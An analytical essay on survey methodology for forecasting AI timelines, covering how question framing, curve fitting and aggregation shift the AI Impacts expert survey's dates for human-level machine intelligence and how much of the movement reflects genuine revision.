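Training makes forecasters more accurate in general. Tetlock told his class that about an hour of exercises in probabilistic reasoning improved people's judgments by about 10% over the following year. He called this remarkable because such effects usually fade much sooner. The course, called CHAMPS KNOW, taught forecasters to look for comparable past cases and correct for common biases, among other things. *Developing expert political judgment* tested it over four years of tournaments and found gains in accuracy of 6% to 11% over untrained forecasters. These scores cover every kind of question, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain, if any, came from paying attention to the length of the window.

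A more direct remedy is to change the question. Mellers's forecasters each saw one window, and Tetlock and Gardner suspect that the superforecasters did well because they thought of other windows without prompting. An organiser can prompt everyone to do so by asking about three months, six months and a year together, much as surveys of AI researchers ask about several dates. A forecaster who has just written 40% for three months will find it hard to write 41% for six without wondering why. This won't fix everything, since most students in the desk problem got at least one answer wrong even when they saw both questions together.

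Replacing multiplication with addition also helps. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is There Something Special with Probabilities?*, found that people combining several risks mostly add when they should multiply. They were consistently correct only when the problem was set out so that adding gave the right answer. Hazards can be added across periods. A 40% chance over three months is an accumulated hazard of 0.51, so six months at the same rate gives 1.02, which a table or calculator converts back to a 64% chance. People who only need the answer can be told the long-term risk directly, as Slovic and colleagues did for car journeys.

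Time decay on forecasting sites needs even less skill, because a computer can do it. A site could offer a button that lowers a forecast for the time elapsed, or it could lower the forecast automatically on a schedule the forecaster chooses and send an alert when relevant news appears. The forecaster would still have to decide how the hazard rate changes over time. A constant rate would be wrong for a debt-ceiling negotiation, and an automatic decline based on it would introduce an error that leaving the forecast unchanged would have avoided.

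An organiser who can't retrain forecasters can still give more weight to those whose answers are coherent. Mellers and colleagues review experiments in which people answered a set of coherence problems before making forecasts. In some cases, weighting each person's forecasts by their score on those problems made the combined forecast more than 30% more accurate than a simple average. Asking people about several windows would provide a coherence score without a separate test. The score should be used with caution, because a person who answers 50% to everything would get a perfect one.

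## How much do AI timelines depend on fixing years or probabilities?

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask each person for three points on their cumulative distribution, which makes the length of the window hard to overlook. Surveys can ask for these points in two ways. A fixed-years question names future years and asks for the probability of the event by each. A fixed-probabilities question names probabilities and asks how many years it will take to reach each one. Someone with a settled forecast should give points on the same curve either way. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, however, people who got the fixed-years question put human-level AI twice as far away as people who got the fixed-probabilities question.

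### Who took part and what they answered

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey. The researchers emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Each respondent received $50 or an equivalent reward for completing the survey, which typically took about 15 minutes.

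The survey randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two forms of question, with equal chances, and used that form throughout. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, this was to reduce confusion. Any gap between the forms is therefore a difference between two random halves of the sample, and no respondent had to reconcile the two kinds of answer.

The fixed-probabilities group estimated how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The fixed-years group estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. For other milestones, the longest period was 50 years instead of 40. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, and the organisers kept it so that results stayed comparable.

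Grace and colleagues excluded 555 answers, about 3% of the total, because the probabilities fell as the dates moved later. They also excluded 117 answers in which the three probabilities added up to exactly 100%, from people who had made that mistake in other answers. These respondents may have thought they should divide 100% among the three dates. Answers of "never" were recorded as 100 million years.

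To get from three answers per person to a single date, the analysts first fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. If respondent i gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the fitted curve Fᵢ is the gamma curve with the smallest value of

(p₁ − Fᵢ(t₁))² + (p₂ − Fᵢ(t₂))² + (p₃ − Fᵢ(t₃))²

They then averaged the heights of all n curves at each date:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

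The year in which this average reaches 50% is the survey's headline date.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

In 2023 the headline date for HLMI was 2047, 24 years away. The average curve for the fixed-probabilities group alone reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while the curve for the fixed-years group reached it after 34 years, in 2057. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they gave the two forms equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

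Neither group's forecasts gave even odds of HLMI by 2047. The fixed-years group's raw answers put the chance at roughly 40% on average, so the fixed-probabilities group's curve must have been at roughly 60%. The headline date would have been seven years earlier if the survey had used only the fixed-probabilities form, and ten years later if it had used only the fixed-years form.

Adamczewski reports the raw answers, before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

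| Years from 2023 | Chance of HLMI, fixed-probabilities group | Chance of HLMI, fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | about 26% (interpolated) | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | about 83% (interpolated) | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

The interpolated figures assume a constant hazard rate between the stated dates. No interpolation is needed at 20 years, where the forecasts are 50% in the fixed-probabilities group and 30% in the fixed-years group. The fixed-years group's forecasts reach 10% after 10 years instead of 5, and 50% after 40 years instead of 20.

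The two sets of medians also imply different changes in the hazard rate over time. With the fixed-probabilities medians, the rate keeps rising, from 2.1% a year for the first five years to 3.9% for the next fifteen and 5.4% for the thirty after that. With the fixed-years medians, it peaks in the 2030s, rising from 1.1% a year in the first decade to 2.5% in the second, then falling to 1.7% over the following two. Neither pattern is reliable evidence of how researchers expect the hazard to change, because a list of medians needn't match any one person's forecast and people round their answers.

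Differences between the people in the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. The survey assigned the forms at random, and the analysis used 875 answers from the fixed-probabilities group and 837 from the fixed-years group. Even if the 38 missing answers would all have come from people who expected HLMI very soon, adding them would hardly move the fixed-years group's median.

The 17-year gap is large compared with the other differences in the survey. Respondents who did their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, while neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect. The headline date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

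However, researchers who answered the same form disagreed far more than this. In the fixed-probabilities group, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance ran from 7 to 50 years. In the fixed-years group, the middle 70% of answers for the chance within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. The form of the question therefore explains little of the disagreement among individual researchers, but it affects the average a lot because most individual differences cancel out there.

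### Narrower milestones and other surveys

The gap also appears for an event less vague and distant than HLMI. The survey asked when machines would be able to do the job of a retail salesperson better and more cheaply than a human. In the fixed-years group, the median chance by 2043 was 50%, but about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave 2043 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. The fixed-years group's median chance by 2073 was 90%, while more than 85% of the other group gave an earlier year for a 90% chance.

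Grace and colleagues say that fixed-years questions produced systematically later predictions than fixed-probabilities questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020) complained in *Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement* that the 2016 finding lacked a statistical test. The significance tests that Grace and colleagues published for 2023 don't test this difference, because they compare 2023 with 2022 and use only the fixed-probabilities answers.

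The figures for the retail salesperson allow a rough test of whether chance explains the difference between the two groups. At least 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the even-odds date at 2043 or earlier. If the fixed-years group held the same views, about 85% of its members should have given a chance of 50% or more for 2043. At most 75% did, because a quarter of them answered 30% or less. The gap is therefore at least ten points, which is about three and a half standard errors with about 390 people answering each form, so chance is a very poor explanation, at least for 2023.

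AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports 1,580 usable responses and a headline date of 2042 for HLMI, without splitting it by question form. AI Impacts has kept both forms in its later surveys because the early ones showed that wording mattered. If the forms differed in the same proportion as in 2023, the 2042 date would combine a date of about 2037 from one form with a date of about 2050 from the other. Those two dates are only a guess until someone compares the two groups' answers.

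### Do the curves or the averages create the gap?

The published figures of 17 and 34 years come from fitted and averaged curves, so the processing might have created or exaggerated the gap between them. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to find out how much such processing choices affect the survey's results.

Adamczewski found faults in the curve fitting. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a person's answers but usually not all three. In the worst cases, it matched two answers and missed the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to one. This happens because the squared-error formula treats a five-point miss near 99% as no worse than a five-point miss near 50%. He judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor for this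 reason.

To fix the problem, he tried a formula that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, then other standard curves such as the Weibull, and finally flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly. None of them changed the combined curve much, which somewhat surprised him. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable.

How people's forecasts are combined matters more. Grace and colleagues took the mean of the probabilities at each date, while Adamczewski prefers the median. Suppose three people give an event a 1%, 5% and 60% chance by some early date. The mean is 22% and the median is 5%, because one optimist pulls up the mean. By a later date, the same people might say 50%, 95% and 99%. A single doubter then pulls the mean down to 81%, while the median is 95%. Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it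 for every milestone he compared. Using the median therefore makes the group look more certain about the timing.

He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. One advantage is that taking the median of the probabilities at each date gives the same curve as taking the median of the dates at each probability. Means don't have this property, and the mean of the dates is useless here. In the fixed-probabilities group, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years. In a group of 875, four answers of "never", each recorded as 100 million years, could produce that figure. The geometric mean of the odds, which Atkinson used to combine published AI forecasts, also fails, because a single probability of 0% or 100% can determine the result for the whole group.

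The choice of method makes little difference to the gap between the question forms, though. The raw medians, which need no fitted curve, put even odds at 20 years for one form and 40 for the other. The published method, which uses gamma curves and means, gives 17 and 34. Both dates are about 15% closer, but the second is still twice as far away as the first.

A calculation without a gamma curve also puts the figure close to 34 years. On average, the fixed-years group gave a 34.7% chance within 20 years and a 54.6% chance within 40. If the hazard is constant between those dates, the average passes 50% after about 35 years. The gap must therefore already be present in people's answers, and its causes must lie in how they respond to the two kinds of question.

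Combining the two groups' answers still requires some curve, because the groups answered at different points on the distribution. Fixed-years questions also refer to different calendar years each time the survey runs, so an analyst has to interpolate to compare the chance of HLMI by 2043 across surveys.

### All tasks or all occupations

The survey contains an even larger gap from a different source. Some respondents gave dates for HLMI, which covers every task. Others gave dates for the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The headline dates for a 50% chance were as follows.

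| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation seems to be either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. If doing every task does imply doing every occupation, the probability given for all occupations by any date should be at least as high as the probability for all tasks. In the survey, it was lower four times.

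This gap remains when both events get the same form of question. The raw medians from 2023 show the effect of changing the event and the effect of changing the form:

| Event | Years until an even chance, fixed-probabilities group | Chance within 20 years, fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 years | 30% |
| All occupations | 70 years | 2% |

For a forecast 20 years ahead, asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities lowers the median chance of HLMI from 50% to 30%. Keeping fixed years but asking about occupations instead of tasks lowers it further, to 2%.

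The form of the question also affects answers about occupations. The fixed-years group gave a 10% chance within 50 years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave a 10% chance within 40 years. Assuming a constant hazard between its answers, the fixed-probabilities group's forecast implies a chance of about 26% within 50 years.

A difference in meaning can't explain the gap between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, because both questions describe the same event in the same words. With tasks and occupations, however, respondents may have had different events in mind. The preprint lists several possible reasons. For example, respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work but pictured tasks as something done on a computer. They may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers replacing their workers, which would take longer.

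The questions also had different lead-ins. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs that would be automated. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate could easily lead people to give a later date for automating all jobs. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which of these explanations is right.

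Opinion about the full automation of occupations is also unusually polarised. Adamczewski found that, for dates around 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents put the chance near zero and another put it near 100%, with few people close to the average. Answers about HLMI also varied widely, but they never split into two camps.

People who cite the survey mostly leave out the later date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for either event. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. A more recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gives 2047 as a key finding and mentions full automation when discussing how sensitive expert surveys are to framing.

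Adamczewski's remedy is to pool the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, weighting them equally. His preferred version also uses flexible curves and medians.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, gamma curves, means | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled, flexible curves, medians | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

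The 26-year shift in the middle column comes almost entirely from including occupations. When Adamczewski applied his curves and medians to the two events separately, their 50% dates hardly moved. Using medians matters more at the ends, and helps explain why the pooled forecast reaches 80% seven years earlier than the published forecast for tasks, even though the pooled forecast includes the much later answers about occupations.

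Pooling the two questions makes sense if they describe the same event and people answered differently only because of the wording. Adamczewski considers this a legitimate view, though he is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. He also notes that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should also object to 2047. But those answers are at least about the same event. If respondents really thought machines could do every task decades before they could do every job, the pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of either event. It seems better to report a date for each event, with the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities results given separately.

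## Why do the two question forms disagree, and which is more accurate?

A forecaster with one fixed curve for the probability of an event by each year can't give conflicting answers to the two question forms. If the curve reaches 50% in 2043, the forecaster would answer "50%" when asked for the chance by 2043, and "2043" when asked for the year by which the chance is 50%.

The same holds for groups, so two random halves of a large sample should agree, apart from chance. For the retail salesperson's job, the share who expected at least a 50% chance by 2043 differed between the halves by at least ten percentage points. So at least about one in ten researchers would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both forms.

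Each person answered only one form of the question, so nobody can say which researchers would have answered the other form differently. A tenth of them might change their answers drastically between forms, or all of them might shift a little. Some may shift in the opposite direction, which would hide part of the inconsistency.

### Where the gap is largest

The survey's first round asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to both question forms. For 24 of the tasks, the fixed-probabilities group's median date for a 10%, 50% or 90% chance was exactly ten years away. The fixed-years group also gave a probability for ten years, so the two groups' answers can be compared without fitting a curve.

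| Chance within ten years, fixed-probabilities group | Number of tasks | Average chance within ten years, fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9% |
| 50% | 15 | 42% |
| 90% | 6 | 51% |

The two question forms nearly agree on unlikely tasks and disagree most on likely ones. Part of this pattern comes from noise. Each researcher judged only four tasks, so each median is based on few answers. A task that reached 90% partly by luck in one group will tend to get a lower figure in the other. But a gap remains across all 32 tasks. Assuming a constant hazard between stated dates, the average chance within ten years is 59% for the fixed-probabilities group and 40% for the fixed-years group.

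AI Impacts also found the gap on most of the questions in an earlier trial with paid online workers, so it is not peculiar to AI researchers. The fixed-years form tends to give later forecasts, but not on every question. In a sample of ten comparisons, Levermore (2023) found that it gave a later forecast in five, the same forecast in three and an earlier one in two. Among the 24 tasks in the table, its forecast was later for 15, the same for five and earlier for four.

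### Testing the possible causes

One kind of anchoring can't be the main cause of the disagreement. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number just seen or used as a starting point. A researcher who reads "10, 20 and 40 years" may assume these dates cover the sensible range and that much of the probability falls inside it. For a distant event, this would raise the probabilities and make the forecast earlier, but the fixed-years form gives later forecasts.

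Anchoring on the present fits better. Someone looking for the date of a 50% chance may count forward from today and stop too soon, which would make the fixed-probabilities dates too early. Someone looking for the chance by a given date may start from zero, because the event hasn't happened yet, and adjust upwards too little, which would make the fixed-years dates too late. If this explanation is right, the best answer lies between the answers the two forms give. Organisers could test it by asking some people for the latest date or the highest probability first.

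Weak sensitivity to the length of the window, as in the forecasts about Assad, explains the disagreement less well. In 2023 the fixed-years group's median chance of HLMI rose from 10% within ten years to 50% within 40, while a constant hazard would have raised it only to 34%. Insensitive forecasters should also give near dates too high a chance and distant dates too low a chance, but the fixed-years group gave lower chances than the other group at all three dates.

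People favour round numbers of years. The median date for an even chance was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 tasks. But if everyone rounds in the same way, their answers stay in the same order, so the median of the rounded answers is the original median, rounded. A median of 40 years might become 50, but is unlikely to become 20. People also round probabilities, and nine of the fixed-years group's 32 medians for ten years were exactly 50%.

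Some of those 50% answers may mean "don't know". In the Health and Retirement Study's 2006 interviews, 23% of the people who gave their chance of living to 75 said 50%, and only 37% of those confirmed that they meant an even chance (Comerford and Robinson, 2017, *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*). Answers like these would pull high probabilities down, which fits the bottom row of the table. They would also pull low probabilities up, so they can't explain why the fixed-years group's median chance of HLMI within ten years was only 10%, when the other group's answers implied about 26%.

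### Zero is easier to write than "never"

A person who doubts that an event will ever happen can easily enter 0%, but may struggle to name a year. In the raw answers that Adamczewski published, at least 15% of the fixed-years group gave the full automation of occupations a 0% chance within 50 years. "Never" was rare in the group asked for years. It counted as 100 million years, so a single "never" would have put that group's mean date for an even chance of HLMI more than 100,000 years away. The mean was 1,310 years, so apparently nobody in that group answered "never" to that question.

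Even so, this difficulty can't explain the gap between the medians. If a doubter reluctantly writes 100 or 200 years, that answer is still above the median and doesn't change it. If many doubters had skipped the fixed-probabilities form, its median would be earlier, but slightly more people answered that form than the fixed-years form.

Another possibility is that people asked "How many years until a 50% chance?" answer as if the event were certain to happen eventually, because the question implies that the chance will reach 50%. The fixed-years group may instead allow for the event never happening. If so, the fixed-years group's probability at every date should equal the other group's multiplied by the same number, the chance that the event ever happens.

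For HLMI in 2023, that fraction was about 0.38 at ten years and 0.60 at both 20 and 40 years. The last two figures are what we would expect if the typical researcher gave HLMI a 60% chance of ever arriving. But doubt about arrival doesn't explain the gap for narrow tasks. The fixed-years group gave laundry folding a 99% chance within 50 years, so hardly anyone doubted that it would happen, yet they gave it only 55% within ten years, compared with 90% in the other group. Asking researchers how likely HLMI is ever to arrive would show whether their doubt is large enough to matter.

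### Living to an age or dying by it

Wording can matter a lot even when people know the subject well, as when they forecast their own deaths. Payne and colleagues asked people for the chance that they would either live to a certain age or die by it. In all three of their studies, with 2,300 respondents in total, the "live to" wording led to longer expected lives.

Alliance for Lifetime Income's *New Takes on the Annuity Puzzle* (2022) describes the designs. In the first study, 1,444 Americans aged 18 to 83 used sliders to answer one of the two wordings for several ages. On average, the live-to group gave a 55% chance of being alive at 85, while the die-by group gave a 68% chance of being dead by then, which implies a 32% chance of being alive.

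The second study, of 514 people aged 45 to 65, found a similar difference. Changing the wording shifted their average estimated life expectancy by about ten years, while good health was associated with about 7.5 extra years. In the third study, people listed their thoughts about either living to 85 or dying by 85. Those asked about living to 85 had more thoughts about living, and people with more positive thoughts about reaching 85 gave themselves a better chance of doing so. This suggests that naming an outcome brings to mind reasons it might happen.

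The first study also varied whether the list of ages started at 55, 65 or 75, and this made no difference to the answers. That is mild evidence against anchoring on the first date offered, but it doesn't rule out anchoring on the whole range of dates or on the present.

The live-to and die-by effect can't directly explain the gap in AI surveys, because both question forms ask about HLMI arriving. But it suggests that asking about HLMI not arriving might produce a third answer. If people exaggerate the chance of whichever outcome they're asked about, researchers asked for the chance of no HLMI within 20 years would give more than the 70% implied by the fixed-years group, and the implied arrival date would be even later.

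Comerford and Robinson also varied the form of the answer, which makes their study closer to the AI comparison. They randomly assigned British residents to a live-to or a die-by wording, and asked either for probabilities at the ages of 65, 75, 85 and 95 or for a single age. They analysed answers from 417 people. When people gave probabilities, the die-by wording lowered estimates of life expectancy by six or seven years, much as in the earlier studies. When they gave a single age, it raised the estimates by three years. A second study, using a representative British sample, found the same reversal, with average ages of 83.5 for "die by" and 81.7 for "live to".

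AI surveys ask about the event happening, so the die-by wording is closer to theirs. With that wording, people who gave probabilities expected to die nine years earlier than people who named an age. In the AI surveys, by contrast, people who gave probabilities for fixed dates put the event later. With the live-to wording, the two forms of answer gave nearly the same life expectancy.

*A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy* (Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer, 2016) reports a Dutch survey that found a difference in the same direction as the AI gap. The chances people gave of surviving to various ages implied an average lifespan of 83.6 years, while the ages they said they expected to reach averaged 80.2. The two measures were only moderately correlated, so the difference varied from person to person.

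These results are good evidence against a general rule that fixed dates produce later forecasts, but weaker evidence about what causes the AI gap. A person who names one age is giving a best guess, which may not be the age they have an even chance of reaching. People have also seen many others grow old and die, while nobody has seen HLMI arrive.

Comerford and Robinson also found little sign that people are drawn to 0%. Among those under 65, 18 people in the live-to group said they were 100% certain to reach 65, but only three in the die-by group gave a 0% chance of dying by then. AI researchers may be more willing to answer 0%, since it is easier to rule out someone building a machine within ten years that can do every job than to rule out one's own death.

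### Naming values or naming probabilities

Decision analysts Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) compared the two forms more directly in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*. Participants compared uncertain quantities with a probability wheel, a disc on which a marked share represents a chance. The researchers fixed the probability and looked for the matching value of the quantity in one method, and fixed the value and looked for the matching probability in the other.

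Fixing the value worked slightly but consistently better. The answers were more often in the right order, more accurate and more precise. This method was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it. These results modestly support fixed-years questions. But such a small advantage might not carry over to AI researchers, who type their answers without a wheel to compare them with and are judging an event that may be decades away.

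A newer experiment, reported in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), supports using fixed probabilities, but for a different purpose. In it, 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate. In one format, they divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the other, the probabilities were fixed at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, and people gave the value for each.

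Fixed probabilities made it easier to identify good forecasters. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges. However, some people misunderstood the fixed-probabilities format and gave values that went down when they should have gone up. The two formats also used different scoring rules, so we can't tell from the experiment which gives more accurate forecasts on average. Researchers who want to find the best forecasters in an AI survey might still prefer fixed probabilities, even if fixed years were more accurate on average.

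People are more overconfident when they state an interval themselves than when they judge the chance that a given interval is right. The psychologists Peter Juslin and Anders Winman, with colleagues, suggest that this is because people treat the few cases they can recall as a fair sample of all cases. This works for judging the share of cases that fall within a given interval, but not for judging the range, because a small sample usually misses the extremes.

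Suppose someone recalls four past projects, chosen at random, to forecast how long a fifth will take. If asked for the chance that it takes less than ten years, they can give the share of the four that did, which is right on average. If asked for an 80% interval, they might give the range from the shortest to the longest. But the fifth project has only a 60% chance of falling within that range, because it has a one-in-five chance of being the shortest of the five and the same chance of being the longest.

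In an AI survey, this mistake would make the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early, and leave the 50% date about right. It could therefore explain some of the disagreement about likely tasks, but not why the two forms gave such different median dates for an even chance of HLMI, or why the 10% date was also earlier on the fixed-probabilities form.

### Scoring the forecasts from 2016

The survey's organisers say they don't know which form is more accurate, but some of their questions can now help to answer this. Levermore scored the fixed-probabilities answers for the 32 narrow tasks in early 2023. He judged that ten had become feasible, while the answers had implied about nine. The Brier score (lower is better) was 0.21. It would have been about 0.27 if the answers had put every task 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if they had put every task 1.5 times sooner.

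This is weak evidence against later forecasts, but the fixed-years answers are not just the other group's answers stretched over a longer period. Levermore couldn't score the fixed-years answers because their earliest date was ten years after the survey. That date arrived in 2026, so both forms can now be scored on the same 32 tasks. No one seems to have published a comparison yet.

If the hazard is constant between stated dates, the fixed-probabilities medians imply that about 19 of the 32 tasks should be feasible after ten years, while the fixed-years medians imply about 13. In a fair test, judges who didn't know the forecasts would first decide which tasks were feasible at the ten-year mark. Each form would then receive a Brier score calculated over all 32 tasks, including those not yet feasible.

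Much would depend on the six tasks to which the fixed-probabilities group gave 90%. On these, the fixed-probabilities form would clearly be more accurate if five or six had become feasible, and clearly less accurate if three or fewer had. If four had, the result would depend on which four. Levermore had already counted two of the six as feasible in 2023: sorting long lists and answering factual questions. The other four were telephone banking, folding laundry, beating the best StarCraft players from a video of the screen, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play.

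Those four are hard to judge because the survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. A lab might be able to build a StarCraft player that meets the conditions without ever building one. Levermore counted only public achievements, which he thought probably made his count too low.

Mathematics milestones can also be hard to judge. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who had predicted that AI systems wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI produced a run of new theorems, she decided that her prediction had failed, but then found this more ambiguous than she had assumed. The 2016 survey's question is stricter because it requires a system to prove publishable theorems routinely and autonomously, and to come up with them as well. Respondents gave this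 a 10% chance within ten years under one form and 5% under the other, so a Yes would be strong evidence against both forecasts but would barely help show which form is more accurate.

The 32 tasks also provide much less evidence than 32 unrelated ones would, because progress in language models affects essays, translation, programming and several kinds of question answering. On the fixed-probabilities form, only four tasks had a median date for even odds more than ten years away. A form that did better on the next ten years might do worse on dates around 2050, where the disagreement about HLMI matters most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the lack of resolved forecasts is a wider problem for the field.

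### Average the answers, show the conflict or draw the curve

Averaging the two forms, as the survey does, is never less accurate than using the worse form alone. It can be less accurate than using the better one, for example when that form is already right. For HLMI in 2023, the combined date is more accurate than either form's date if the best answer is between about 21 and 29 years away.

Asking each person both questions would show who is inconsistent and by how much. A researcher might say that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, then later give 30% for the same period. The survey could then show both answers and ask which one they want to change. Organisers should save the original answers. They should also vary the order of the questions, because some people will work out the second answer from the first, making their answers consistent without showing what they would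 have said if asked only the second question.

This would make the survey longer, but a few hundred volunteers would be enough to learn a lot. Zhu and colleagues have already had people answer the same questions in both formats, in the first and last of five forecasting surveys. If most AI researchers who saw that their two answers conflicted moved towards one of them, we would know which they trusted more, but not which was more accurate.

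Having respondents draw the whole curve would remove the conflict between the two question forms. Adamczewski notes that respondents to the AI survey typed three numbers and never saw the curve that the analysts fitted to those numbers. A website could draw the curve immediately, show the chances it implies for other dates, and let respondents adjust it until they agreed with all of them. The curve must be able to level off below 100% for people who think the event may never happen. Its starting shape and the last year on the axis could also anchor their answers, so organisers should vary both.

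Respondents could also build the curve without writing percentages, which Comerford and Robinson recommend avoiding in questions about lifespan. For example, they could place 20 counters, each worth 5%, in boxes for different decades and one marked "never". This gives people who doubt the event will happen an obvious place to put their counters, and the cumulative chance can't fall as the deadline moves later. But counters can't express a chance between 0% and 5%, and people may spread them across whatever boxes they see. A trial with different sets of boxes would show how much the choice of boxes affects the forecasts.

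## How much of the movement in AI timelines is genuine revision?

In 2016 AI researchers as a group gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. By the end of 2024 they gave the same odds by 2042. This 19-year difference may not measure how much researchers changed their minds. Eight years without HLMI should have pushed the date later, so opinion may have moved further than the date did. The surveys also reached different people each time, which could have moved the date without anyone changing their mind.

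### Four surveys of AI researchers

The effect of elapsed time depends on how much probability the earlier forecast had placed on dates before the next survey. The 2016 forecast reached 10% in 2025, nine years ahead. If the hazard rate was constant up to that date, the forecast had placed about 7% on dates before the next survey, in August 2022. Elapsed time alone would then have moved the median to the date at which the old curve reached 53.5%.

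That date depends on how steep the curve is just after 2061. The hazard rate averaged 1.6% a year between the 10% and 50% dates, and if it stayed there, elapsed time would have moved the median later by four years. But these curves tend to flatten. On the 2023 curve, Adamczewski marks 20% at 2031, 50% at 2047 and 80% at 2110, so the hazard rate falls from 2.9% a year before the median to 1.5% after it. If the 2016 curve flattened in the same way, elapsed time would have moved the median later by nine years. The table gives both estimates for each survey.

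| Date of survey | Median date | Remaining time | Actual shift since the last survey | Shift expected from elapsed time | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 2061 | 45 years | | | |
| August 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 1 year earlier | 4 to 9 years later | 5 to 10 years earlier |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 13 years earlier | 1 to 2 years later | 14 to 15 years earlier |
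| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 5 years earlier | 1 to 2 years later | 6 to 7 years earlier |

The last column includes any effect of surveying different people, which the dates alone can't separate from a change of opinion.

Portfolio summarizes the series as a wait that shrank from 45 years to 18. Of that 27-year drop, 8 years are due to time passing and 19 to the forecast date moving earlier.

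The estimated effects of elapsed time are probably too large, because they come from applying the formula to a combined curve, which gave a misleading result for Ann and Ben. Much of the 7% probability that lapsed by 2022 may have come from a minority who expected HLMI very soon, in which case everyone else had little to adjust. For example, a researcher with a median of 2061 who expected the hazard to rise in proportion to the time since 2016 should have moved that median later by only five months. The revision between 2016 and 2022 could therefore be as small as one or two years.

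A revision that small could easily come from chance or from choices in the analysis. AI Impacts first published the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, then changed it to 2060 after revising its code and data cleaning. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report on the 2019 survey, combined the 2016 answers differently and got 2058 instead of 2061. So the forecast probably did move slightly earlier, but we can't tell by how much.

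The later changes are much less sensitive to these choices. Only about 2% of the probability lapsed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and about 3% between 2023 and 2024. Elapsed time could have moved the median at most a year or two later, but the median actually moved 13 years earlier and then another five.

### The date for a 10% chance

Grace and colleagues note that between 2016 and 2023 the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved earlier while the date for a 10% chance moved later. Elapsed time is a simpler explanation for this than researchers becoming more doubtful about the near future and more hopeful about the long run.

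| Date of survey | Date for a 10% chance | Date expected from the 2016 curve and elapsed time | Genuine revision since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 2025 | | |
| August 2022 | 2029 | 2029 | none |
| October 2023 | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years earlier |

By 2022, most of the nine years to the original 10% date had passed without HLMI, so the date had to move later unless opinions changed. It moved four years, exactly as the old curve implies. By 2023 the old curve implied a date of 2030, but researchers said 2027. That is a revision of about three years toward earlier dates, even though the 10% date was two years later than in 2016. These figures have the same weakness as the earlier ones because they come from a combined curve, but elapsed time affects the 10% date more strongly than the median for almost any plausible curve.

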